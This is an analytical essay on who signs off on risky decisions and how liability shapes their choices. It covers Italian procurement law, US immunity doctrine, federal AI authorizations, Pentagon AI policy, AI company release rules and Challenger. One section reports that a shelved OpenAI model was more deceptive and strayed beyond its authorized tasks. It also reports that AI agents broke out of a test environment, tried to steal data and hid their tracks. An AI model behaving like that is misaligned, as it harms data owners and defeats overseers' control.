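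The Constitutional Court upheld the rule in 2024 as a temporary answer to an exceptional situation (Piccolo, 2025, *L'approccio difensivo nell'amministrazione attiva*). The judges warned that a permanent version would be unlawful, because liability for intent alone would let glaring negligence go unpunished.

The effect is hard to measure because the same decree also set explicit deadlines for awarding contracts, made the responsible official liable for missing them, and simplified the award procedures. The anti-corruption authority, ANAC, found that award procedures in France, Germany, Spain and Italy were shorter in 2021–2022 than in 2018–2020. The reduction was much larger in Italy, and ANAC suggested that the deadlines and the liability for missing them might be the reason.

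Simpler procedures are a rival explanation. *Recent regulatory reforms in Italian public procurement* (Bafundi, Camboni and Valbonesi, 2025) compares works contracts that became eligible for simplified procedures under a reform with contracts that did not. Simplified procedures made awards significantly faster without making overruns more likely during construction, although public buyers paid more where suppliers had little reason to compete. ANAC's comparison can't separate the effect of simpler procedures from that of liability. Lorenzoni (2023), in *Defensive Bureaucracy in Italy*, written while the rule was still in force, thought it too soon to judge the reform but saw no sign that punishing inaction more heavily had ended the fear of signing.

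A later study found defensive behaviour even under the 2020 rule. Maltese and Rovigatti (2026), in *Administrative litigation and public procurement outcomes*, linked Italian procurement records to court records for 2023–2025, when officials were liable for their actions only if they intended the harm. After a bidder took an authority to court, that authority published 30 percent fewer works tenders, and the tenders were on average 55 percent smaller. It also made more direct awards and held fewer open competitions. The changes were larger in municipalities with weak administrations.

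These lawsuits target the authority, so the study doesn't measure the effect of personal liability. It does suggest that officials try to avoid litigation even when the law protects them from most of the cost. Part of the fall in contract size might have happened without the lawsuits, because bidders mostly challenge large contracts, and an authority that has just published an unusually large one is likely to publish smaller ones next.

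### Abolishing a crime and capping a debt

Officials also feared prosecution for abuse of office, which covered unlawful favours and unlawful harm. Battini and Decarolis found that 6 percent of the nearly 46,000 officials who ran building contracts from 2000 to 2016 had been reported to the police for it, compared with 1 percent for corruption, extortion and embezzlement combined. Reports were about 3 percent less likely when officials awarded contracts by a rigid lowest-price rule that excluded unusually low bids. In practice, that rule made the award close to a lottery, and researchers have linked it to inefficiency and collusion among bidders. It is defensible in Hood's sense because an official who lets chance choose the winner is hard to accuse of favouritism.

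The definition of the crime kept changing. In 2020 the legislature limited it to breaches of specific legal rules that left the official no discretion. Within months, the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest criminal court, held that an official who used a discretionary power for an improper purpose could still commit it. Judges had also widened the offence after legislators narrowed it in the past. An official might therefore not be able to tell from the statute whether signing would be a crime.

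Parliament abolished the crime in August 2024. Supporters of the repeal pointed out that very few cases ended in conviction. In *Abuse of Abuse of Office*, di Martino (2026) cites a widely repeated figure of nine convictions in 5,000 cases but adds that reliable official data are hard to find and that their interpretation is contested. A low conviction rate could mean that prosecutors harassed honest officials, or that the crime was hard to prove. Either way, conviction was not the only threat, because prosecution alone could block a promotion. The repeal's effect on officials' decisions is still unknown. The repeal fell in the middle of the period that Maltese and Rovigatti studied, and their main estimates treat that period as a whole.

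When the 2020 rule expired, a broader reform of the Court of Auditors replaced it. DLA Piper's *Court of Auditors' authority reform enacted* (2026) summarises the law, which took effect on 22 January 2026 and also applies to pending cases. Officials are again liable for gross negligence, but the law now defines it, mainly as a clear breach of the law or a misreading of established facts. An official who follows prevailing case law or a competent authority's opinion is protected from liability.

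The law also caps what an official owes. Except in cases of fraud, the maximum is 30 percent of the loss or two years' gross pay, whichever is lower. Someone who earns €60,000 and negligently causes a loss of €100,000 would owe up to €30,000. For any loss of €400,000 or more she would owe up to €120,000, so she has no further financial reason to prevent a loss from growing beyond €400,000. Battini and Decarolis had recommended a cap in 2019, modelled on one for doctors, because officials could then calculate the worst case before signing.

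Officials can now be punished for delay too. In projects that use the European Union's pandemic recovery money, an official responsible for exceeding the time limit by more than 10 percent can be fined between €150 and two years' gross pay. Everyone who manages public resources must also buy insurance. Lorenzoni (2026) reviewed the research and found no clear evidence that insurance makes officials less defensive. Legal uncertainty and complexity appeared to matter more.

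Naples's chief prosecutor, Nicola Gratteri, called the proposed reform a whitewash in an interview quoted by Giustizia Insieme, an Italian legal journal. Even Battini, Bottino and colleagues (2026), who take defensive behaviour seriously, think in *Responsabilità pubbliche in trasformazione* that parts of the law go too far in relieving officials of responsibility. They also object to the court's new advisory role, which protects officials from a finding of gross negligence if they ask the court for an opinion and follow it. This adds a step to the process mainly to protect whoever asks. The 2020 survey suggests that the step will be popular with officials.

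Hood's second method also appears in the law, which now presumes that elected politicians acted in good faith, especially when technical or administrative officials endorsed their decision. This gives ministers a reason to collect officials' signatures and officials a reason to withhold them. The law has been in force for less than a year and cases are slow, so its effect on officials' behaviour will be hard to judge for some time.

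### Brazil and China

Brazil made a similar change in 2018, after years of complaints about an *apagão das canetas*, a "blackout of pens". Under Law 13.655, officials are personally liable for their decisions and technical opinions only in cases of intent or gross error. The law also tells judges to consider the real obstacles an official faced. But the federal audit court applied the gross error test only to fines, and kept using the older standard of ordinary negligence when it ordered officials to repay losses. In 2024 the Supreme Court accepted that legislators may limit liability to serious fault. Brazilian lawyers have debated the law far more than anyone has measured its effects, and the disagreement over the standard would make it harder to compare decisions before and after 2018. As Italy found with abuse of office, a narrower rule gives officials little security if judges may read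 it broadly.

The data from China are better, though the threat to officials there was harsher. The anti-corruption campaign that began in late 2012 exposed local officials to prison and expulsion from the Communist Party. *Frightened Mandarins* (Wang, 2022) compares local officials' activity before and after investigations began, which was possible because they reached different places at different times. Approvals of development projects slowed once investigators arrived.

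Fear is only part of Wang's explanation. Before the campaign, officials received bribes and favours for moving projects along, and close contact with businesses helped them do it. Investigations removed these rewards and made the contact dangerous. A fall in approvals may therefore include both bad projects that would have passed only with a bribe and good ones that honest officials had become afraid to approve. The punishments were also so severe that the study provides little evidence of how officials would respond to a fine.

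### The judges' case for immunity

American judges chose the opposite solution to Italy's, without any data of this kind. In *Gregoire v. Biddle* (1949), a man sued two attorneys general and other officials for holding him for more than four years as a German enemy alien. He said they had acted out of malice, and that a hearing board had already found him to be French. The court of appeals assumed this was true and still dismissed the case. Judge Learned Hand agreed that a guilty official should be liable, but reasoned that nobody can tell a guilty official from an innocent one until after a trial, so letting the case proceed would put both through one. He wrote that this burden would "dampen the ardor of all but the most resolute, or the most irresponsible".

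Judge Learned Hand expected liability to deter all officials except the brave and the reckless. This matters for anyone designing sign-offs because it is the same selection problem as with the two candidates, whose thresholds differed because one had less to lose.

This absolute protection shields malicious officials along with honest ones, and the Supreme Court later adopted a narrower rule for most officials. In *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982), Ernest Fitzgerald, an Air Force analyst, sued two White House aides over his dismissal, which came after he told Congress about cost overruns on a transport plane. The court held that officials with discretion are immune from damages unless they violate a clearly established right that a reasonable person would have known about. It dropped an earlier test of the official's good faith because questions about motive usually led to long inquiries and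 a trial. The court wanted to prevent legal costs, distraction from public work, able people refusing office, and the timidity that Hand had described.

Critics dispute the factual basis for this reasoning. In *Police Indemnification* (2014), Schwartz collected payment records for civil rights cases from 44 of the largest American police jurisdictions between 2006 and 2011. Victims received more than $730 million, of which officers paid 0.02 percent and their employers paid nearly all the rest. Because officers almost never pay, fear of bankruptcy can hardly justify their immunity. In *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), Schwartz examined cases in five federal districts. Judges used immunity to dismiss only about 4 percent of the cases in which officials could have claimed it, so the doctrine seldom spares officials litigation either.

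Defenders of immunity can reply that it also discourages people from suing, which dismissal rates don't capture, and that a lawsuit is unpleasant even when an employer pays. But the second point implies that much of the burden is blame and lost time, which immunity from damages only partly removes.

The "clearly established" test works poorly for new technology because it depends heavily on earlier cases with similar facts, so the first victims of a new kind of harm often get nothing. For the same reason, the test would usually protect an official who deploys an unfamiliar AI system, however carelessly she read the file. The Italian definition of gross negligence comes closer to making her liable, since misreading established facts can count against an official even if no court has ruled on a similar system.

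### Fear, corruption and excuses

Italy's Court of Auditors rejects the claim that officials are afraid to sign. According to Piccolo, it told the Senate in 2020 that nobody had shown that weaker controls make administration more efficient. It blamed confused legislation and staff who were too few and poorly trained. Some legal writers go further and argue that people came to believe in the "fear of signing" because politicians and commentators kept repeating the phrase.

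Several facts favour the court. Judges find against the official in most cases about public contracts, which requires at least gross negligence. Officials who complain of fear also mostly choose to act when a questionnaire gives them a concrete decision. Projects run late for other reasons as well. According to *Do local court inefficiencies delay public works?*, an OECD working paper, total delay in carrying out Italian municipal contracts was more than twice as long in the quarter of areas with the slowest courts as in the quarter with the fastest.

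Stricter control may also have reduced corruption. Battini and Decarolis note that the share of works contracts going to firms whose owners or managers were under investigation for corruption-related crimes fell from 17 percent to 12 percent between 2012 and 2019. Over the same years Italy rose from 33rd to 25th among 35 European and former Soviet countries in an index of perceived corruption. Parliament also created the anti-corruption authority and passed other reforms in this period, so personal liability can't explain all of the improvement, but some of the caution that officials now describe as fear may have replaced favouritism.

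In *Is Corruption Good for Your Health?*, Lichand, Lopes and Medeiros (2016) studied Brazil's random audits of municipal spending. The audits reduced corruption in health programmes, but municipalities also spent less, and some local health indicators got worse.

To tell whether liability mainly stops careless and corrupt awards or mainly frightens honest officials, researchers would need to know which projects officials delayed or abandoned. In the first case, these should be the projects that would have gone wrong, while in the second, sound and unsound projects should be affected alike. The Italian tender study measured how long projects waited but not how they turned out, so the two or three weeks of delay could have allowed useful scrutiny or been wasted.

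I think the evidence supports a limited version of the complaint. More active enforcement does slow Italian officials, but by much less than people assume in the political debate, and the 2020 rule did not stop authorities from retreating after a lawsuit. Both sides also agree that the rules are unclear, which matters more for a designer than the size of the penalty. At least three-quarters of the officials in the 2020 survey found the rules on public contracts extremely complex, and the Court of Auditors blames confused legislation too. If an official can't tell a lawful award from an unlawful one, a heavier fine won't help her do so, and she may respond by signing as little as possible.

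## How government officials approve AI systems

American officials who approve AI for their own agencies sign by name, as Italian officials do. They risk blame for what they approve but almost never risk owing money, and many lack the staff to check what they sign. These approvals cover systems the government itself will run, so they are separate from proposals to let the government block a company's model.

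### From security plan to signature

Before a US agency could switch on the claims-ranking tool, officials would have to accept two kinds of risk. The director or a similar official would sign for the AI's effects on claimants, as the White House budget office memo requires. An authorizing official would sign for the security of the computer system the tool runs on. This second signature is the authorization to operate (ATO), which ordinary software also needs.

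*Unpacking the Authority to Operate (ATO) Process* (Porchia and Finkenstadt, 2025) describes the seven steps as the Air Force follows them. The agency first prepares, which includes deciding who does what and what evidence the official will want. The team then rates how much damage would follow if somebody stole, altered or blocked the system's information. The claims tool would probably rate "moderate", the middle of three levels, because of its health and income records. The rating guides which security controls the team chooses, such as limits on who may log in and deadlines for installing software fixes. The government's standard catalogue has more than 1,000 controls. Several hundred apply to most military and intelligence systems, according to *Outpaced* (Carroll, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. The team puts the chosen controls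 in place, and an assessor checks that they work.

Suppose the assessor finds twelve weaknesses in the claims tool and the team fixes nine. The other three are the residual risk, the risk that remains after the controls. A contractor may do the assessment, but only a government official can accept the residual risk. She can refuse or sign a memo that sets conditions and an expiry date. If she signs, staff then monitor the controls. The Air Force requires a new authorization every three years or after a major change. Carroll notes that the rules don't define a significant change precisely, which is awkward for AI because a vendor may update a model every few weeks.

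Under the Air Force's definition, the official explicitly accepts the risk to the organisation's operations, assets and reputation, to individuals, to other organisations and to the nation. However, she bases the decision on an agreed set of security controls. She could approve the claims tool after an excellent review of its passwords and encryption, and it could still send handwritten claims to the back of the queue. When she accepts the risk, she decides that the agency and the public will bear it, whereas an insurer takes on the risk itself.

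### What happens to officials when a system fails

The 1988 statute that protects FDA reviewers from negligence suits covers federal employees generally, including authorizing officials. After the largest failure, the consequence for individual officials was losing their jobs. In 2015 the Office of Personnel Management, which keeps federal employees' records, discovered that hackers had stolen data on about 21.5 million people. In November 2014 its inspector general had warned that 11 of its 47 major systems had no valid authorization, and had recommended that the director consider shutting such systems down. The director, Katherine Archuleta, kept them running and resigned in July 2015. The chief information officer, Donna Seymour, retired in February 2016, days before a congressional hearing. The agency and a contractor later settled the victims' lawsuit for $63 million.

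In April 2015 the chief information officer extended every expired authorization in a single memo, which brought the paperwork up to date without a new assessment of any system.

In August 2025, in a case involving much less harm, Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem dismissed 24 employees of the disaster agency FEMA, including its chief information officer and chief information security officer, after a hacker got into its network. The department said it had closed the gap before anyone could take sensitive data, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Noem terminates 24 FEMA workers for failing to address cyber vulnerabilities* (2025). The reports don't establish whether any of the 24 had signed an authorization for the systems involved.

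In neither case did an official clearly lose a post for accepting a risk that the file had described fairly. Archuleta had kept unauthorized systems running, and the department accused the FEMA staff of failing at basic security. There is little precedent for removing an authorizing official who reads the file and signs honestly, but such officials may still worry after 24 people lose their jobs at once.

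### How long approval takes

Complaints about authorizations to operate (ATOs) are easy to find, but measurements are scarce. Carroll searched public and internal government records for benchmarks of how long approvals take, overall or by step, and found none. People also measure from different points. Programme managers count from the contract award, while authorizing officials count from the day they receive a complete file.

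The best measurements come from FedRAMP, a government-wide programme that reviews cloud services once so that many agencies can authorize them. FedRAMP (2025) reported that its final review used to take more than a year, and at times nearly two, but took under 30 days by September 2025.

| Time | What it covers | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 6 to 18 months, sometimes 24 | A typical military approval, start to finish | Porchia and Finkenstadt's 17 interviews and their reading of earlier work |
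| Up to 36 months | 20 projects across several federal organisations | A cybersecurity firm's internal survey, which Carroll reports |
| More than a year, then under 30 days | FedRAMP's final review only | FedRAMP's own records |

Some reported approval times are much shorter, such as five weeks for the Air Force's "fast track". Carroll warns that nearly all claims of dramatically quick approval concern teams that already had an approved system and the staff and automation to support it. FedRAMP's 30-day figure likewise excludes the time a company spends preparing its file and, under the older route, finding an agency to sponsor it. FedRAMP itself had estimated that the whole process took two to three years.

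### Fear, staffing or paperwork

FedRAMP's improvement helps to separate the possible causes of delay, because officials' personal liability did not change. The queue was long relative to planned output, which explains much of the old wait. The programme started the year with nearly 90 services waiting and a plan to finish 50, so a service at the back would have waited almost 22 months even if reviewers had feared no consequences. Managers then moved nearly all the staff onto the backlog, and the programme finished 131 services. FedRAMP (2025) reported in July that the queue had fallen below 15 and that a typical review took less than five weeks, about what would be expected at that pace.

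The programme's board also told reviewers to stop trying to eliminate all risk and instead check that agencies had enough information to weigh it themselves. The old aim looks like blame avoidance, since nobody can fault a reviewer for demanding too much security, but it may have been habit. Both changes came at about the same time, so we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

Paperwork causes another part of the delay. For companies seeking a first military approval, Carroll estimates that the early steps take a disproportionate share of the time. They have to find an official with the right authority, get passwords for the official's document portal, and learn which controls the official cares about. In the survey of 20 projects, more than half lost time to passwords or portal access, and those that took over a year cited unclear expectations. The estimate rests on practitioners'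 accounts, but it suggests that fear at the moment of signing doesn't explain much of the delay, which occurs before the official has a file to sign.

Workload alone can also create a queue. Some authorizing officials are responsible for hundreds of systems and have only a few staff. An official with 300 systems on a three-year cycle has 100 renewals a year, or about two a week, plus any new systems.

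Carroll nonetheless argues that fear matters. An official is always safe refusing or asking for another document, but a quick approval can hurt her if a breach follows, and nobody holds her accountable for how a delay affects the people waiting. In the private rule, her blame for a wrongful refusal is close to zero. This is a reasonable account of the official's incentives, but the evidence for it is testimony. Staffing and paperwork explain most of the delay that anyone has traced.

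A staff shortage can lead to a doubtful approval as well as a slow one. FedRAMP spent five years reviewing GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data, and never got all the encryption evidence it had asked for. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found that FedRAMP authorized the service despite reviewers' "lack of confidence in assessing" its security. ProPublica later attributed the decision partly to a lack of resources. The approval came with what the reporters called a kind of "buyer beware" notice (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *On Microsoft's Lousy Cloud Security*). This left the judgement to each agency's authorizing official, who relies on FedRAMP because she can't do the review herself.

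### Why one official won't rely on another's approval

The Air Force has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each for a different area such as aircraft, finance or logistics, and they don't all want the same paperwork. In a realistic example invented by Carroll, a Pentagon programme manager gets Air Force approval for a commercial drone system and takes it to an Army unit that will use it in much the same way. The Army's official dislikes the format of the paperwork, values different controls and declines to approve the system, so the programme manager puts together a second file.

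Officials have been trying to end this repetition for years. In January 2024 the Defense Innovation Board's *Lowering Barriers to Innovation* recommended that any software service with an ATO in an approved cloud be open to other military users of that cloud at the same security level. In the defence act for 2025, Congress then told the military to write a policy requiring its branches to accept each other's security analysis.

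The only count of successful reuse comes from FedRAMP, which recorded 350 new agency approvals based on existing reviews in fiscal year 2025. This suggests that officials will rely on a shared assessment when they can find and read one. Military officials often can't, because they can't search each other's files and must ask for access to each one. Nobody seems to count how often an official sees another's approval and rejects it.

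Officials are sometimes right to reject a colleague's review of an AI tool. An authorization to operate (ATO) covers software together with its users and their task, so a tool that is safe for planning patrols may not be safe for guarding a base. But an official who relies on a colleague's review also takes the blame for that colleague's mistakes and gets no credit for the months saved. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether an official rejected a review for good reason or to avoid blame.

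The same patchwork allows teams to shop for a lenient official. Carroll describes programmes that search for any authorizing official who will take them on, and favour those known for requiring little documentation and reviewing less stringently. As with the five managers in the earlier example, the team can end up with the most optimistic signer. Teams that know the system can avoid cautious officials, who still slow down teams that go to the obvious person.

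### The Pentagon's case against "blockers"

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tried to change these incentives. The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy that lists ATOs, testing, certification and contracting rules among the "blockers" to eliminate. Under the strategy, a Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. The latest AI models should reach users within 30 days of public release, and anyone who denies a data request from the department's AI office must justify the denial within seven days.

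The strategy makes refusal riskier for the signer. The department ranks AI projects by speed and impact each month, so people will notice an official who holds one up, and the memo adds no penalty for a bad approval. If this raises the cautious official's blame for a wrongful refusal from almost nothing to 24, while her penalty for failure stays at 99, the highest chance of failure she will accept rises from 1 percent to about 20 percent. That limit is right for a system whose failure would do four times as much harm as its success would do good, but it is too strict for a scheduling assistant and far too lax for software that proposes targets.

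Hegseth's memo defends the change on the grounds that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If this means that a bad system does less harm than a good one does good, the acceptable probability of failure is above 50 percent, and officials should sign for some systems that will probably fail. More charitably, it could mean that most systems are safe enough that delaying them has a larger expected loss than approving them. That could be true on average but false for the few systems that can kill people. Applying the same reasoning to every system repeats the mistake of using one standard of proof for every disease.

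Defenders of the policy can point to losses caused by delay. A former intelligence officer whom Carroll quotes believed that civilians had died because software fixes were waiting for an ATO. According to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, Hegseth argued that the department should treat such barriers as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". In the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, which concerns national policy more broadly, the side in favour held that falling behind technologically is the most dangerous risk.

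Critics mostly accept that the old process was too slow. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, call the removal of barriers overdue but argue that the department hasn't built the capacity to evaluate the systems it now deploys. In May it went from one approved supplier of advanced AI models on its most highly classified networks to eight, without a matching increase in evaluators. They also argue that operators come to distrust a model and stop using it when nobody has identified how it fails, so hurried approval may not speed up adoption. The department also missed its July deadline for demonstrating its priority projects. *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a 2026 law-journal comment, argues that the memo makes oversight a negotiable exception instead of a baseline.

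The two sides disagree more about what was causing the delay than about the value of speed. A waiver helps if a pointless rule was holding up a good system, but it does little if the company was still looking for the right official or the official's staff had no time to read the file. In those cases, waiving a test may remove the most useful part of the process and leave the slowest part in place. The strategy also doesn't specify who accepts the risk that a waived test would have found.

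Congress, by contrast, used its defence act for 2026 to require deadlines for authorizing officials, though only for cloud-hosted systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Carroll adds that the act requires written reasons for delay, a route of appeal, and reports to Congress twice a year on approvals and denials. It also sets binding rules on AI security and assessment teams, Courtney points out in *The AI Acquisition Nexus*, and the board can't waive those rules. Like the FDA's review dates, the deadlines expose delays but don't oblige anyone to approve a system. If the drug evidence is a guide, approvals will bunch up just before the deadlines, and those approvals are the ones to check later for security failures.

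### The staff left to check

In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office examined the military's AI oversight in *Artificial Intelligence*, which reports that the Defense Department had 378 AI uses as of February. The military services and agencies carry out most of the safeguards themselves, with guidance from a central Responsible AI team that had filled only three of its ten authorized posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

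The main council for coordinating the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, and the council still has no charter, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). Staff in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they ran into problems the council could have helped with. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to define the council's role and address staffing.

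GAO also surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI use each. Four respondents said that no requirement for their system matched the department's principles for responsible AI, and three were unsure whether anyone would continuously monitor its outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). These ten selected cases can't be used to estimate a rate for all 378. Still, an official who authorizes a system that nobody monitors won't find out if the approval was a mistake.

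Until August 2025, the AI office reported directly to the deputy secretary. It now reports to the under secretary for research and engineering, who also runs the board that waives requirements. An overseer who thinks the board has waived too much would have to complain to the person who runs it.

A lack of reported failures would therefore be weak evidence that the department's approvals are sound, though none of this proves that the department has approved bad systems.

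### Four other ways to assign the decision

Other rules give the decision to different people and expose them to different kinds of criticism. The current version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, dates from January 2023. The other three rules in the table cover mostly civilian uses.

| Rule | Who decides | What they decide | Consequence for them in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
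| Directive 3000.09 | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before development and again before use | Whether an autonomous weapon leaves people appropriate judgement over the use of force and meets legal and safety requirements | None specific to the review |
| White House budget office memo | The agency's chief AI officer | Whether a high-impact use may skip a required safeguard | No personal penalty, but the agency must report the waiver and publish a summary |
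| Australia's accountability standard | Accountable officials and use case owners | Officials report high-risk uses, and owners assess and monitor them | None |
| Canada's directive on automated decisions | The deputy head of the department for high-impact systems, and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, for the highest | Whether the system may operate | Measures under the law on public finances, if the department breaks the directive |

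The weapons review is likely to lean towards refusal, because all three signers must agree. If the signers judged independently and each had a 20 percent chance of wrongly approving a particular bad weapon, all three would approve it less than 1 percent of the time. If each also had a 10 percent chance of wrongly refusing a good one, at least one would refuse it 27 percent of the time. Erring towards refusal is sensible for weapons that choose their own targets.

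However, weapons that the department classes as semi-autonomous don't need this review, which gives a team that wants to avoid getting three signatures a reason to describe its weapon that way. Some supervised defences against incoming attacks are also exempt, and the deputy secretary can waive most of the review for an urgent military need. The department doesn't publish a list of the weapons that passed or failed, so outsiders can't check either prediction. The rules may change soon, since the House Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence bill includes a section on updating policy for autonomous systems.

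Chief AI officers probably lean towards approving waivers under the White House memo, because their job includes promoting AI in their agencies. The memo limits this bias by requiring a written finding, specific to the system, that the safeguard would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. Publishing summaries of the waivers also exposes officers to some blame for careless ones. The Pentagon's strategy requires neither such a finding nor publication from its Barrier Removal Board. The published waiver summaries could eventually show how often and why officers grant waivers, but not whether the systems then caused harm.

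Australia's standard does not require an approval signature. The accountable official emails the Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) after her agency has decided to deploy a high-risk use, and according to the standard, this is not intended to stop the deployment. She can share the role with colleagues or hold it as the chair of a committee. Nobody outside the agency can refuse, so the arrangement should favour whatever the agency already wants, which is usually to deploy. Every six months, agencies must send in a register that lists each use's risk rating before and after safeguards. If the second rating is nearly always low, the DTA will have grounds to ask whether owners are defending their projects rather than assessing them.

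Canada's rule comes closest to the logic of the approval threshold, because the approver's rank rises with the possible harm. A questionnaire scores each system and assigns it one of four levels, from brief and reversible effects to irreversible ones. Systems at the lower two levels need no special approval, so minor tools avoid the delay of a senior signature. But the team that wants the system also answers the questions, and a slightly lower score can remove the need for the deputy head's approval. The rule is likely to produce too little caution just below the third level and too much above it. Departments publish their assessments, so a researcher could check whether scores cluster just below the third level.

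No published data yet confirm any of these predictions. FedRAMP's records come closest. They show that reviews became much faster, but not whether services approved in 30 days have been less secure than those that took two years. Finding out would require matching each approval to later breaches. To assess refusals, agencies would also need to record what their staff used instead and how poorly it met their needs.

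## When the signer profits from release

Executives at AI companies can gain a great deal from a release, because it brings in customers, raises the value of their shares and keeps rivals from getting ahead, whereas government officials gain little when a system they approved works well. Executives are therefore likely to accept too high a chance of failure unless a heavy penalty offsets those gains. Four leading developers have published rules for deciding on releases, but none sets a legal penalty for the person who decides.

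### Who decides at four AI companies

The rules for models that might cause catastrophic harm are in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework*. The last three date from 2025.

| Company | Who makes the final decision | What they have to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Whether the risk assessment is adequate and the release should go ahead |
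| OpenAI | The chief executive or someone the chief executive designates, with advice from an internal Safety Advisory Group | Whether the safeguards are sufficient and the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google DeepMind | An "appropriate corporate governance body", such as an internal safety council | Whether the safety case is adequate |
| Microsoft | The executive officers in charge of AI governance, or their delegates | Whether safeguards bring the risk down to low or medium, and whether the benefits outweigh what remains |

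OpenAI's arrangement comes closest to the personal sign-off of a US authorizing official, because one person accepts the remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee, chaired by computer science professor Zico Kolter, oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them. The committee can halt a release, but Kolter would not tell the Associated Press whether it ever had (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*).

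At Anthropic, staff draft a risk report, colleagues criticise it, and the two signers decide. The signers then send the report to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no shares in the company. The board and the Trust have to approve the report only when the case for release relies heavily on the risks that other developers impose anyway. The argument that most easily excuses a release therefore needs more people's approval, though somebody at Anthropic still has to judge how heavily the case relies on it.

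Anthropic also exposes its signers to blame. At least 200 employees receive the full report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Since April 2026 the trust has been able to request an outside review and veto the company's choice of reviewers, according to Anthropic (2026). But the signers now have more discretion than before. The company originally promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, but its February 2026 rewrite of the policy dropped that unilateral promise, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

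An executive who lies to investors or takes a direct part in a wrongful act can still be liable under general law. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, sued OpenAI and named its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant. They alleged that the company had rushed the release of a chatbot model to beat a competitor. OpenAI denies that it caused the death. Delaware, where many of these companies are incorporated, lets a company's charter protect its senior officers from some shareholder claims over careless decisions. An executive who approves a dangerous model in good faith therefore has little reason to expect to pay damages personally.

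### A release that OpenAI cancelled

Executives sometimes refuse to release a model even without the threat of personal liability. On 28 September 2026, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, who leads safety work at the company, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

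OpenAI had other reasons to refuse besides the public interest. That summer, about 1,200 of its AI agents had broken out of a test environment, tried to steal data from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and covered their tracks, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026). Another model that ignored its limits would have brought OpenAI far more blame than usual, and it would also have been a worse product for paying customers. OpenAI also lost little by refusing, since it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

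The case shows that blame and commercial prudence can stop a release, but not that they usually do. To estimate OpenAI's approval threshold, an outsider would need comparable test results for both the models it released and the one it shelved.

### The engineer who would not sign

A refusal to sign off holds inside a company only if nobody else there can sign instead. On 27 January 1986 engineers at Morton Thiokol, the maker of the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that the next morning's launch would be much colder than any before it. Rubber rings sealed the joints in the boosters, and the engineers feared cold rubber would seal too slowly to hold back the burning gas. In a conference call that evening they advised NASA not to launch below 53°F, the temperature of the coldest previous launch.

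NASA managers challenged the evidence. Thiokol's managers asked for a break. During the break, one of them told the head of engineering to put on his management hat, and afterward the managers recommended launching the shuttle Challenger. NASA asked for the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior engineer at the launch site, refused to sign and said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. Joseph Kilminster, a vice president in Utah who had backed the engineers before the break, signed and faxed the document. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

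McDonald was thinking about blame, and in this case that led him to the right answer. Kilminster had seen the same evidence, and his company was negotiating a contract with NASA worth about $1 billion. As with the FDA's voucher approvals, the organisation got its signature by asking somebody else. The presidential commission that investigated the accident found that the NASA officials who made the final launch decision did not know about the engineers' objections.

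A heavier penalty might not have stopped Kilminster. In *The Challenger Launch Decision*, the sociologist Diane Vaughan (1996) describes how damaged rings had come back from several successful flights, and how NASA and Thiokol had come to treat the damage as acceptable over the years. If Vaughan is right, the managers did not think they were taking a serious risk. A law that punishes people who knowingly do so would probably not have applied to them, though a law against carelessness might have.

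Thiokol gave up $10 million in fees, and no manager faced prosecution. After McDonald testified about the dispute, the company moved him to a lesser job. When members of Congress threatened its contracts, the company reversed the demotion and put him in charge of redesigning the joint.

### Bankers who could lose their wives' money

The clearest evidence that personal losses restrain people who profit from risk comes from nineteenth-century New England. Under the national banking laws, shareholders in a failed bank could owe up to the face value of their shares, on top of losing the shares. Bank presidents were shareholders, so they could lose household wealth if their bank failed.

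Marriage law affected how much of that wealth creditors could take. Traditionally, most of the money and movable property a woman brought to a marriage became her husband's, so his creditors could seize it. New laws protected the wife's property, but only for couples who married after the change. Suppose two bank presidents each had $10,000 of his own and married a woman with $20,000. The one who married before the change could lose $30,000, and the other only $10,000.

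*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) uses this difference to study banks from 1867 to 1880. Banks whose managers had married after the change borrowed more relative to their capital. They were also more likely to break lending rules and to "evergreen" bad loans, renewing them so that they didn't appear as losses. In the depression of 1873 to 1878, these banks lost more capital and deposits.

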